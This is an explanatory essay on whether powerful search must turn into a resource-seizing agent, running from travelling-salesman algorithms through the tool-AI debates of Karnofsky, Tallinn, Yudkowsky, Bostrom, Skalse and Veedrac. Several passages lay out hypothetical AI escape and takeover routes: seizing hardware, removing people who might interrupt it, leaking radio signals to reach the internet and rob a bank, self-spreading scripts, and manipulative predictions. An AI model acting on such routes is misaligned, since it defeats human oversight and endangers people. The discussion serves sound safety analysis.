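# Whether a powerful search for the best answer must become an agent that seizes resources

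## What search, argmax and agency mean

In computer science, a search is a procedure that generates candidate answers to a problem, scores them and returns the best one it has found. Route planners, chess programs and microchip layout software work this way. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether an extremely powerful search would only return answers or would start taking over computers, energy and matter to return better ones. Much of the disagreement depends on a few terms from computer science and decision theory that writers use in different senses.

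The *set of candidates* contains everything that could count as an answer. The *objective* is the function that gives each candidate its score. The *argmax* (short for "argument of the maximum") is the candidate in the set with the highest score, and the *maximum* is that score. If several candidates tie, any of them can be the argmax.

The most direct way to compute an argmax is a loop of about ten lines of code. It scores each candidate on a list in turn and keeps the one with the highest score so far. When the list runs out, the candidate it has kept is the argmax. The loop works the same way whether the candidates are numbers, bridge designs, or plans for buying up a company, but the list can be too long to get through.

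### The travelling salesman

The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest loop that visits every city in a set once, given the distances between them. The candidates are the possible loops, or tours. The objective is the negative of the tour's length, so the shortest tour scores highest.

With twenty cities and a fixed starting point, the other nineteen can be visited in 19! orders (19 × 18 × 17 and so on down to 1). Half of these are duplicates, because each loop has the same length in both directions. A computer that scored a billion tours a second would need roughly two years to score the remaining 19!/2, or about 6.1 × 10¹⁶. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10³⁰ tours, which would take the same computer some 10¹⁴ years. A machine a million times faster would still need more than a hundred million years. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of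 the universe* calculates that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang, which is fewer than the number of tours of eighty-five cities, about 1.7 × 10¹²⁶.

In 2025 a team at the University of Waterloo in Canada finished computing the shortest tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, with a proof that no shorter one exists. The number of possible tours has more than 367,000 digits. The team could do it because "argmax" is the name of a result, and a ten-line loop that checks every candidate is only one way to get it, usually a terrible one. Better methods rely on *pruning*, which means discarding groups of candidates without examining them.

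Pruning can discard many candidates without losing the best answer, as the Held–Karp algorithm (1962) does when it finds the shortest tour of a set of cities. Suppose a tour leaves home and visits eleven cities, with others still to come. If we fix which city is the last of the eleven, the other ten could have come in any of 10! orders, about 3.6 million. The order of those ten doesn't affect the options for the rest of the tour, so only the shortest of these beginnings can belong to the shortest tour. The algorithm keeps that one and drops the others, along with every complete tour that would have started with them. It does this for every group of cities and every possible last stop, so the work grows roughly as n²2ⁿ for n cities. At a billion steps a second, that takes under half a second for twenty cities and about sixteen minutes for thirty, while the plain loop needed 10¹⁴ years for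 thirty to return a tour of the same length.

Even so, the work slightly more than doubles with each new city, and 81,998 cities are far too many. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes a different kind of pruning, branch-and-bound. The program first solves an easier problem in which a link between two stops can be partly in the tour, say half in and half out. Every real tour is also an allowed solution to the easier problem, so the length of the easier problem's best solution is a lower bound on the length of any tour. The program then picks a link, splits all tours into those that use it and those that do not, and computes a new lower bound for each group. If a group's bound is no shorter than a tour already found, the program discards the whole group without examining its tours. For the Korean bars, the search had to deal with 2,121 such groups. The computation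 took three months and, on a very rough estimate, 44 years of processor time.

(This is the largest instance on a road map. The largest of any kind, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, came from a chip-design application, and Concorde, the program also behind the Korean result, solved it in 2005–06.)

### Two meanings of "approximate argmax"

Most searches only approximate the argmax. "Approximate argmax" can mean either an answer guaranteed to score near the maximum or the best answer found within a limit on time or computation. An argument that holds for one meaning may fail for the other.

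The simplest fast method is to always go to the nearest unvisited city. Such a rule of thumb is called a *heuristic*. For twenty cities it takes about 190 comparisons, and when cities are scattered at random over a plane, the tour is on average about 25 percent longer than the shortest, which is decent. But on some specially arranged maps the rule produces the worst possible route. Someone who has only the nearest-neighbour tour cannot tell whether it is close to the shortest or far from it.

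Another method, nearly as simple, comes with a guarantee. It requires that the direct way between two cities is never longer than a detour through a third (the triangle inequality). Azarmehr and Behnezhad (2026), in *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time*, give the argument in two sentences; more slowly, it goes like this:

1. Find the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the cities. This is easy to compute.
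2. Deleting one link from the shortest tour leaves a network that still connects everything. So the tree is no longer than the shortest tour.
3. Walk along every link of the tree twice, out and back. The walk visits every city and is twice as long as the tree.
4. Wherever the walk would return to a city it has already visited, go straight to the next new one. By the triangle inequality this never adds length.

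The lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) give the result: shortest tour ≤ this tour ≤ 2 × tree ≤ 2 × shortest tour. So on every map that obeys the triangle inequality, this tour is at most twice as long as the shortest one, and we know this before running the program.

A cleverer way of completing the tree lowers the factor from 2 to 1.5. Nobody beat that figure for four decades, until Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan (2020) did so in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP*. Their improvement holds on average over the algorithm's random choices, and they could show only that it is larger than 10⁻³⁶. They also note that guaranteeing a factor of 123/122 (less than one percent above the optimum) is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of problems where nobody has found one. Without the triangle inequality, even a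 very loose guarantee is NP-hard.

The result that a one-percent guarantee is hard to get applies to methods that must be fast on every map. It doesn't rule out the Waterloo team's exact answer for 81,998 stops, which took 44 processor-years on a single map. Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading heuristic program for the problem, had a tour within 0.1 percent of the optimum less than an hour after receiving the data. The next day he found the shortest possible tour, though nobody knew it was the shortest until the proof was complete about two months later. Until then, the tour was an approximate argmax only in the sense that it was the best found so far. The proof didn't change the tour, but it showed that no further computing could improve it.

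Both meanings can also apply to the same answer. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page tracks the search for the shortest tour of 1,904,711 towns and other inhabited places around the globe. Yuichi Nagata found the record tour in October 2025. It is about 7.5 million kilometres long and beat the previous record by 44 metres. It is the best tour anyone has found, and a lower bound that Concorde computed in 2007 shows that it is within 0.0471 percent of the optimum. The record tour may already be optimal, and any shorter tour could improve on it by at most about 3,500 kilometres.

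### Solvers and agents

Concorde is a *solver*, a program designed only to compute an answer to a formally stated problem. It takes a table of distances and returns a tour. The computation is the same whether or not anybody ever travels the route.

An *agent* is a system that selects its actions for their effects on the world. The standard definition of a rational agent in decision theory uses the same operator as before:

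chosen action = argmax over *a* of Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* runs over the actions open to the agent, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is the utility, or score, of the outcome. The sum is the expected score of the action. The candidates are now actions, and the objective depends on what happens after them. The mathematical operation is the same as in the route planner, which is probably one reason people switch between talking about solvers and talking about agents. Some systems are hard to classify as either. A program that prints a business plan for a human to follow only computes, but if its objective is the profit the plan would bring, it is scoring effects on the world.

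An agent may have reason to pursue things that its objective doesn't mention. For example, an agent whose utility is the number of parcels delivered could deliver more with money and extra vans, and would deliver very little if somebody switched it off. An *instrumental goal* is something sought because it helps with many other goals. The most important one here is computing power, since more of it might help with almost any objective that requires hard thinking.

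The extreme case is *computronium*, which in arguments about AI means matter arranged to compute as much as physics allows. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in 1991 as a hypothetical programmable material on which one could model almost any real object. Their proposal was about hardware, not runaway machines. In *Crystalline Computation*, Margolus (1998) spells it "computeronium" and describes large crystals of identical computing elements, a small chunk of which, at molecular scale, would outdo all the computers then in the world combined.

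### Harm from the answer and harm from the running

There are two quite different ways in which a search might do damage.

The answer a search returns may be harmful when someone carries it out. Suppose a haulage firm has a solver find the shortest tour for its heaviest lorry, and the distance table contains nothing about bridges. The shortest tour may well cross a bridge that cannot bear the load. The solver has worked correctly, because that tour is the argmax of the objective it received. A better optimiser would not help, and could make things worse by finding a short cut over a weak bridge that a weaker optimiser would miss. But no damage happens until the lorry sets out, so a person can check the route first and reject it.

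Every search also takes some resources to run, whatever answer it produces and even if it produces none. The shortest tour of 49,687 British pubs, an earlier result from the University of Waterloo team, took about 250 years of processor time. For that and similar computations, the team used up to several hundred processor cores at times when the university's servers were not otherwise busy. People decided how much computation the search would get, and no tour could have changed that. This is a *fixed budget*, a limit on computation that none of the system's options can change. With an *open budget*, some of the options can raise the limit, for example by renting more servers or breaking into them. Inspecting the final answer can't prevent this kind of harm, because the search takes the resources before there is an answer to inspect.

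The same system can cause both kinds of harm. Suppose the candidates are plans, and the best-scoring plan begins with "acquire a data centre". As long as a human has to approve the plan, the harm lies in the answer. Once the system carries out its own plans and uses the data centre to search for better ones, running the search is harmful too.

The disputed claim is that a sufficiently strong search for almost any objective will seek ever more computing power and, in the limit, turn all the matter it can reach into computronium. Some accept this, arguing that more resources nearly always make a better answer possible. Others reject it, arguing that solving a problem is not the same as acting on the world. A third position is that hardware limits force any real machine to discard almost all of its options unexamined, so its behaviour cannot be inferred from what an unlimited search would do.

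## The case that strong search ends in seizing resources

One of the oldest illustrations of the argument comes from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. He imagined a program asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has been unproven since 1859. Its computers are too slow, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build better ones. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report the idea in one sentence of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003).

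In later versions, the machine seizes more resources. In the Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, it turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium and exterminates humanity in the process. The entry describes the idea as "possibly" originating with Minsky.

The goal in the story is harmless and doesn't mention computers. Steve Omohundro gave the general reason why that may not help in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Whatever goal an AI system has, he argued, the same few instrumental goals will nearly always serve it: staying in operation, keeping its goal unaltered, improving itself and acquiring resources. A theorem prover that somebody reprograms to play chess, for example, proves nothing more. Copies of itself in distant places would protect it against the loss of any one machine. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant tendencies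 that will be present unless something specifically counteracts them. The word implies no urge or feeling. (He argued this informally. Other researchers later proved theorems about which goals make power useful.)

The reason such a system would never have enough resources is less obvious. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains it using the goal of making ten paperclips, which looks easy to finish. An agent with only that goal always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

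The same reasoning applies to the theorem prover. Suppose its utility is 1 if it has produced a valid proof and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a plan is then the probability that the proof is valid. After any number of checks, that probability is still slightly below 1, because the checking program might have a bug or a chip might have failed. If another computer and another check would raise it from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, a plan that includes them scores higher than one that stops without them. This assumes that the objective includes no penalty for using computers and that the system chooses the highest-scoring plan instead of one that is good enough.

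These arguments all concern agents. Minsky's machine can already take things over, and Omohundro's drives belong to systems that choose actions for their effects. It is harder to say whether the conclusion also holds for a program that only computes and reports. Two people argued about this in 2011.

### A planner that only reports

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted the value of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, thought the institute's work was important. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript of their call and the emails that followed.

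In a phone call with Tallinn, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the consequences of different actions couldn't simply report them. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself would have to be safe. For example, the computer must not turn the whole planet into computronium to produce the answer or to check it.

Karnofsky was not persuaded. He wrote that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic very quickly without rewriting their own code, and that the same could happen with prediction. A program could take in data, use the hardware it already had and output a forecast. He compared such a program to Google Maps, which finds a route but leaves the driving to the user.

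On 18 May he sent Tallinn a sketch of the program. With simpler names, it looks like this:

```
score = build_score(user_request)
for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value = score(outcome)
    if value > best_value:
        best_value = value
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a function that scores outcomes. Karnofsky assumed this step would interpret what a speaker wants about as well as a person does. The `for` line then goes through a fixed list of all possible actions. For each action, `predict` predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data too large for any human to process. Karnofsky imagined this function as the human way of making predictions, running on much better hardware. The next line scores the predicted outcome. If the score is the highest so far, the program keeps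 the score and the action. When the list runs out, `report` displays the highest-scoring action in parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions, so the user can explore it like a route on a map.

This is the plain argmax loop with actions as the candidates. Up to its last line, it finds the action with the best predicted consequences, as the standard definition of a rational agent requires. A programmer could make it an agent just by replacing `report` with `execute`.

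Karnofsky later based his definition of a "tool" on that difference in his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, quoted in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014). An agent and a tool both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user. Karnofsky argued that neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything, so it makes no sense to describe the tool as "wanting" something, and there is no reason to expect it to deceive.

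On deception, Grace's notes distinguish a search for a plan that would produce many paperclips if the user followed it from a search for a string of words that would lead the user to produce many paperclips. Only the search for words favours persuasion. A search for plans, which is what Karnofsky's loop does, can rank a plan first even if it is so unpleasant that no user would follow it, because the score takes no account of whether the user agrees.

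He told Tallinn that the program would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. But he denied that it would take anything on its own.

Karnofsky asked which function in the code worried Tallinn, and Tallinn named `predict`. Tallinn had already proposed testing any supposedly safe design by asking what the machine would do with a really hard question, such as whether P = NP (whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). He thought the machine would prefer a future in which it had answered the question, would have powerful subsystems working towards that future, and might know the laws of physics better than its makers. He wanted the designers to explain what guaranteed that the computation had no harmful side effects.

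In June he added that he and Karnofsky had defined the program as better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, which made `predict` "a rug" under which they had swept all the potential problems. Karnofsky answered that a computer can consider an action only if it can estimate the consequences without performing it. He said people predict this way, and he saw no reason why a formula applied to data should start interfering with the world.

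As written, the code supports Karnofsky. The actions, data and hardware are fixed, and nothing in the loop compares different ways of running `predict`. Tallinn's worry applies only if `predict` itself searches over ways of making the prediction, and some of those ways involve acting outside the machine. A function that could forecast the consequences of any action might well need an inner search. But neither of them described how such a function would work, and Karnofsky concluded that they mostly had different intuitions.

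Tallinn also made a simpler objection, that even if the reporting program were perfectly passive, somebody could connect it to a trivial "master" program. The master program would repeatedly query it for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then send that data. Karnofsky granted that such an extension would probably, though not definitely, be easy, but thought people who understood the danger would be unlikely to build it.

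Karnofsky's scenario required that the first AI with general human abilities would be a reporting program, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. By the end of their exchange, Tallinn put the probability of this scenario below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent once he had weighed further evidence. He thought Karnofsky put it at 99 percent or higher. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for the moment.

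### Why a realistic planner may be no safer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, responded to the code in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), starting with the `for` line. He argued that Google Maps does not check all possible routes, and a general planner could not check all possible actions either.

His first example was A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding routes. A* keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. On a road map, the estimate can be the straight-line distance, which is never too high. When the estimate is never too high, A* is certain to find the shortest route, usually without checking most roads that lead the wrong way.

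If A* is too slow, a programmer can use weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate of the remaining distance by a factor such as 1.5. The program then searches more directly toward the destination and usually examines fewer roads. It may miss the shortest route, but the route it finds is at most 1.5 times as long. This is an approximate argmax with a guarantee, and the details of the algorithm determine which acceptable route it returns.

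Rubik's Cube is harder, because there is no perfect way to measure how many moves separate two positions. According to Yudkowsky, it took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Even then, nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position, although it is easy to work out exactly what any sequence of moves will do.

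So a machine that solves problems in general will at best return a good answer. Which one it returns depends partly on the objective and partly on what the machine can easily generate in a limited time. A user might therefore describe the objective perfectly and still not know what kind of plan the machine will return. Pruning makes the search possible, but it makes dangerous plans less likely only if it happens to discard them.

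Yudkowsky also used the cube to argue that a planner that outperformed humanity would have to do original research and write its own code. No human brain finds 20-move solutions by planning in its ordinary way. People had to study the structure of the puzzle, invent a different method, write it as code and run it on a cluster of computers. Karnofsky's picture of the human method on faster hardware leaves out this research and programming.

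Yudkowsky also doubted that `report` was a minor detail. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by Deep Blue, the chess computer, is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. If designers address this by rewarding plans that people can understand, the program will select explanations partly for their effect on people.

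He borrowed an example of how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide. This meets the request, since it ends the disease at no cost. The answer itself causes the harm, without the machine needing any extra computers.

Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software makes suggestions and leaves the decisions to people. Yudkowsky thought this was true mainly of the software people notice. Computers reallocate memory without human approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares within microseconds. Human approval is often too slow or too expensive to be worth having, so changing `report` to `execute` in the last line of Karnofsky's code will often be profitable, and the change is easy.

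### From managing a search to acquiring computers

A planner that writes and runs its own code must choose how to compute. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known attempt to show how those choices could lead to seizing resources. In it, software designed as a tool plans its own search and arrives at a plan that starts with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it, such as humans.

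Written out as premises, with the unstated ones filled in, the argument runs:

1. Software for very hard problems searches for a solution that meets the user's criterion.
2. If its methods are sophisticated enough, the software also manages the search. It makes a plan that covers where to look first, which methods to use, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power.
3. It selects this plan by an internal criterion, such as a high enough probability of finding a solution in the time allowed.
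4. More computing power and fewer interruptions would raise that probability.
5. **The plans it considers include steps outside the machine, and it can predict how those steps would affect the search.**
6. It carries out the plan it selects without asking anyone.

Therefore it may start to acquire computers and remove people who could interrupt it.

The argument relies on the premise in bold to get from managing a search to acting outside the machine. The first four premises are fairly mild. Many programs already decide which region to search next, and more computing power often does help. Carrying out the plan without asking is also normal as long as the plan concerns only the search, since a solver that stopped for approval whenever it chose a branch would be useless. But choosing which branch to explore first uses only the computing power the program already has. Buying a server is a different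 kind of step, and a program can select it only if it is among the candidates and the program has some way of predicting what the purchase would achieve.

The time limit in the third premise does not prevent the search from seizing resources, because it limits how long the search may run but not how much hardware it may use. If the deadline cannot move, adding hardware is one of the few ways left to search further.

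Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of “optimizer”*, quotes Bostrom's passage and objects that the passage never explains the step from solving a problem to optimising the world. A commenter under Skalse's post proposed a mechanism. Suppose a powerful optimiser searches through possible programs for the one it predicts will deliver an answer soonest, then runs it. One candidate might send electricity through the computer so that its circuits emit radio waves, which reach a nearby wireless router and connect the program to the internet. The program then breaks into a bank account, buys hardware and has somebody deliver it and plug it in. It calculates the answer on the new hardware and finishes sooner than a program that started calculating immediately.

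This optimiser doesn't need a goal about money or hardware to favour a program that seizes extra hardware. It ranks programs by how long they actually take, and such a program happens to be fast. The same commenter pointed out that the optimiser could instead rank programs by a fixed formula for their speed, much as computer scientists count the steps of an algorithm. New hardware would then bring no advantage, because it would not change the formula's result.

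That repair shows how much the mechanism depends on details of the design. The score has to measure something in the outside world, such as time on a clock. The candidates have to include programs with outside effects, and the optimiser has to predict those effects well enough to determine that they save time. Even then, it might find an ordinary fast program first. Bostrom wrote only that software "may stumble on" such an idea. He describes how a search could come to seize resources, which is weaker than claiming that every sufficiently strong search will.

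### Strong answers without an agent

Other writers argue for a similar danger without assuming that the search itself breaks out. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, considers an AI tool that must find the best plan for some goal using the resources of the person who controls it. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is some version of turning the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan works better the smarter the AI is. A person still has to carry out the plan, so the harm comes through the tool's answer, but following that answer creates an agent.

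*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) develops the idea through a story about a language model, a program trained to predict text. The model has no wants and no memory between uses, and each use is limited to about as much thinking as a human can do in ten seconds. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. The user then asks for a better way, and the model returns a shell script, a short program for the user to run.

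The script prompts the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips. It then prompts the model for code to carry out each idea and runs that code immediately. The model could write this script without a secret plan, because training had made it good at giving answers that work and it had learned that language models can write simple programs.

In Veedrac's main ending, the user reads the script and doesn't run it. If the user ran it, it might crash or send out a flood of emails and orders. In the worst case, some of the generated code rewrites the script to coordinate its parts better. The improved versions spread to every computer on the local cluster, using a command somebody had once typed to connect to it. One branch starts to keep its results in a database, becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The model has not changed, but the scripts that keep calling it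 have formed an agent around it and taken over more computers.

Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how strongly a process selects for good solutions, because very good solutions to general problems include dangerous ones. An agent is just an effective tool that such a process will often find. Forbidding the model to call itself would achieve little, since the next-best script could call a different model. Restricting the model to giving advice would also achieve little. If asked how to get the most paperclips in a year, it might help its user invent self-replicating machines, which are dangerous no matter who controls them. Veedrac contrasts this with Yudkowsky's view, in which searching over possible futures is central. In Veedrac's story, searching happens only during the model's training and after the script has started to run.

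*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* offers a story and an analogy with human evolution as its evidence. A commenter complained that it turned an intuition into something that looked like an argument, and called the claim that agency and optimising power are independent "clearly false" on any reasonable definitions. The user in the story could also easily avoid the outcome by reading a few lines of code and declining to run them. Veedrac accepts this, but notes that declining would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run the script. The remaining argument is that a system can be harmless in design and still give its user a working agent.

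Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In his review of the book, Adler emphasizes two differences between rocketry and AI. Rocket scientists can steer precisely even to unfamiliar destinations, while AI companies are still practising "alchemy" when they try to aim their systems at particular goals. Engineers can also pay for another attempt after a failed landing, whereas a failure to control a superintelligence could kill everyone.

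These points answer a natural reply to Omohundro. If his drives are present only when nothing counteracts them, developers could give the system a goal that rules out seizing computers. That works only if they can reliably set the goal, or at least survive their mistakes long enough to correct them. But both the reply and the answer concern systems that already pursue goals in the world. Setting the wrong goal would make such a system more dangerous, but it would not enable a program like Karnofsky's to do more than print its report.

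## The case that solving a problem is not acting on the world

Karnofsky made his public case for programs that only report in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. The institute hoped to design a goal so carefully that a very powerful agent could pursue it safely. Karnofsky thought switching on such an agent would have a more than 90 percent chance of causing disaster, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He wanted people to build tools instead, and complained that the institute had ignored this option.

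Karnofsky's main evidence was ordinary software such as Google Maps, where a user who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings and get another. Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on air, but it can also list its top candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky argued that programmers can make any software display its results instead of acting on them, as long as it calculates the best action and executes it in separate steps. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring options before acting on one, in which case the steps should remain separable however capable the software becomes. He allowed for exceptions, such as a software copy of a human mind that nobody can take apart, though nobody could install a carefully designed goal in that kind of system either.

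The institute usually discussed an "oracle" as an agent that people lock in a box and question. Karnofsky's tool is different because it has no goal that escaping would serve. He made a related complaint about Omohundro's paper on drives, which defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world. Anyone who accepts that definition has already assumed that the AI will be an agent.

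Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need data to score its options, and might do something dangerous to collect it. He replied that a tool treats its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, the program can print what it suggests collecting and why, and people can gradually let it skip this review for kinds of collection they have seen to be harmless. He gave a similar answer about self-improvement: a tool could improve its successor for a set number of rounds and then stop. In both cases people decide how much data or how many rounds to allow, and the program can only recommend more.

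This argument still assumes that calculating the best action is passive, which Tallinn and Yudkowsky had both doubted. In an earlier essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, for example to plan which knowledge to acquire. Karnofsky found this reasoning vague. It leaves open whether choosing how to think requires choosing what to do in the world.

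### Two meanings of "optimiser"

Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* gives the clearest argument that solving a problem is different from acting on the world. The word can mean a solver, which runs an algorithm to solve an optimisation problem, or an agent, which pushes its environment towards a particular state. Skalse gives examples, in both directions, of systems that are one but not the other.

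His example of a pure solver is a program for linear programming, which means maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Suppose a bakery earns £2 on a loaf and £3 on a cake. Each takes a kilogram of flour, and the bakery has ten kilograms. A loaf takes one hour of oven time and a cake takes two, and the bakery has fourteen hours. The solver returns six loaves and four cakes, for a maximum profit of £24.

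If the solver were connected to a simulated robot, so that its outputs became motor commands, the numbers six and four would make the robot do something. But there would be no reason to expect the robot to head anywhere in particular, unless someone had designed the connection very cleverly. Making the solver a million times faster wouldn't change this, because it would send the same two numbers, only sooner.

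The opposite example is a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error. Skalse meant the kind that keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation. For example, a robot might move left or right along a corridor of five squares, earning a reward of 1 when it reaches the charger on the fifth. Every number in its table starts at zero. After each move, the program shifts the number for that move halfway towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the largest number for the square it has reached.

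The first time the robot steps right from square four, it reaches the charger, and the number for that move rises from 0 to 0.5. On the next run, stepping right from square three earns no reward but leads to a square whose best number is 0.5. The target is 0.45, so the number for that step rises to 0.225. Over many runs, the increases spread back along the corridor until "right" has the larger number on every square. The robot then goes to the charger from any starting square.

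This robot steers its environment towards one state, but it has no internal search. (Strictly, picking the larger of two stored numbers is a tiny argmax. But the program never works out where either move would lead.)

Skalse objected that Bostrom's passage on software that acquires computers jumps from the first sense to the second. He agreed that a powerful tool might optimise its own computation very strongly. But he had seen no good argument that this would make it select outputs for their effect on the environment, and could not think of one himself. In the comments he added that he had not shown that it could never happen. He thought the argument was inadequate as stated, but allowed that somebody might be able to fix it.

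### Is every solver already acting on the world?

One commenter denied that pure solvers exist, using the example of a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to set true-or-false variables so that a set of conditions all hold. In theory it only handles variables, but in reality it is a computer, a piece of matter that changes other matter. Confining those changes to the computer is an engineering problem, and the engineering might fail. The commenter concluded that every solver is already an agent with guardrails around it.

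Solvers do have physical effects. Concorde, for example, used electricity for three months on the Korean bars. But as another commenter replied, a program that solves the travelling salesman problem will inevitably change something just by running, and this doesn't make it optimise its environment. It would have to systematically bring about a certain state of the environment. *A new definition of optimizer* notes that if a definition requires only that things reliably end up in some state, a toaster counts as an optimiser, because the bread ends up toasted or burnt however you rearrange it. If the word covers toasters, calling a SAT solver an optimiser gives us no reason to expect it to take over a data centre.

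Skalse compared a computer that solves linear programs very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. Both are physical objects, but they behave quite differently, and the first might be the better solver.

The physical objection has some force where a program selects among its own side effects. A solver's power use might blow a fuse, but an ordinary solver does not choose its computations based on what happens to the fuse. If it did, the boundary would leak in a way that mattered. Skalse thought people should examine each case for leaks instead of assuming that all solvers leak equally.

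A commenter argued that a box could hold an arbitrarily strong solver with no agent in it, such as an enormous computer running a brute-force search, but later added an exception for problems where scoring a candidate might activate an agent. For example, if the candidates are programs and the search scores them by running them, a candidate that can break out of the computer may do so during its own test, even if it then gets a terrible score.

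### Training, plans and predictions

Another commenter agreed that a solver won't generally rewrite itself into an agent, but thought a training procedure could do the rewriting from outside. The usual procedure for neural networks is gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a network, each one meant to reduce its error. The commenter thought it very likely that training would often produce a solver early on and an agent later. (Skalse was also one of the authors of Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, on networks that become optimisers through training.)

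Training can produce agents, as the corridor robot shows, but whether it turns a particular solver into one depends on what it rewards. If we train a network to give correct answers to a fixed set of bakery problems, emailing the flour supplier earns it no reward. If we instead reward it for the money a real bakery takes in, and it can send emails, training will reinforce whatever emails bring in money.

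Skalse made a similar point when someone brought up evolution, which seems to have carried on as usual until it produced a species that landed on the moon. He replied that evolution selected organisms for how well they optimised their environment, not for how well they solved formal problems. So humans are not an example of a solver that became an agent by getting better at solving.

In a different reply, the solver has knowledge of the world. Suppose we could write the workings of the world as an enormous SAT problem and ask the solver for a set of actions that achieves some goal. A commenter thought this solver would look like an optimiser of the second kind. When asked whether this would still be true if the solver found the plans but did not execute them, the commenter said it then felt more like the first kind.

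As a matter of definition that seems right, but the plans could still do harm if somebody followed them.

Another commenter argued that making such a system more useful would also tend to make it more like an agent. In this argument, a machine that looks for a cancer cure is more useful if it also has information about cost, pain and public outrage. The more information it has, the more likely it is to predict that it will cure nobody if people switch it off five minutes before it finishes. Skalse found it plausible that a system that outputs plans would come to act like an agent, and said this was compatible with his point.

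But knowing about the off switch matters only if the program also chooses among things to do while it is still searching, and scores them by whether it will finish. Suppose it instead scores plans that begin after it has printed its answer. By then the search is over, so preventing a shutdown during the search can't improve any plan's score.

The last of these replies concerns prediction. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* considers a system that learns by filling in hidden parts of a data file. In an interactive environment, its answers can affect what data it receives next. Once its model of the world includes this loop, it might stop making pure predictions and start giving answers that influence events. In Skalse's thread, the paper's author suggested that such a system might even work out that its own operation could affect its data through unintended channels such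 as radio signals, but was not very confident about any of this.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of that post, a commenter objected that the training doesn't reward manipulation. A manipulative answer might make later predictions easier, but training scores the system on the current one. If manipulating makes the current prediction worse, gradient descent will discourage it. The author replied that good short-range prediction often requires looking further ahead. To predict the next frame on a television screen, it helps to recognise that a commercial break has started, which is also a forecast of the next few minutes.

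That explains how a predictor could come to represent the future, but not why it would choose an answer for its effect on the future. It would do so only if something compared possible answers by how accurate they would make later predictions. And if the data file is fixed, no answer can change the data that comes next, whatever the system knows.

### A program that chooses its own subprogram

The strongest reply in Skalse's thread describes an optimiser that picks whichever program it predicts will deliver an answer soonest, and so picks one that acquires extra hardware.

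Suppose the computer performs a billion steps a second, and the optimiser has three subprograms to choose from:

| Subprogram | What it does | Time on the clock | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Uses a simple method on the existing computer | 11.6 days | 10¹⁵ |
| Clever | Uses a better method on the existing computer | 4.6 days | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Grabber | Spends a day obtaining 99 more computers, then splits the better method evenly among all 100 | about 25 hours | 4 × 10¹⁴, plus the steps spent obtaining computers |

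If the score is the predicted time on a real clock, Grabber gets by far the best score, provided the optimiser can model routers, banks and deliveries well enough to predict that Grabber will work.

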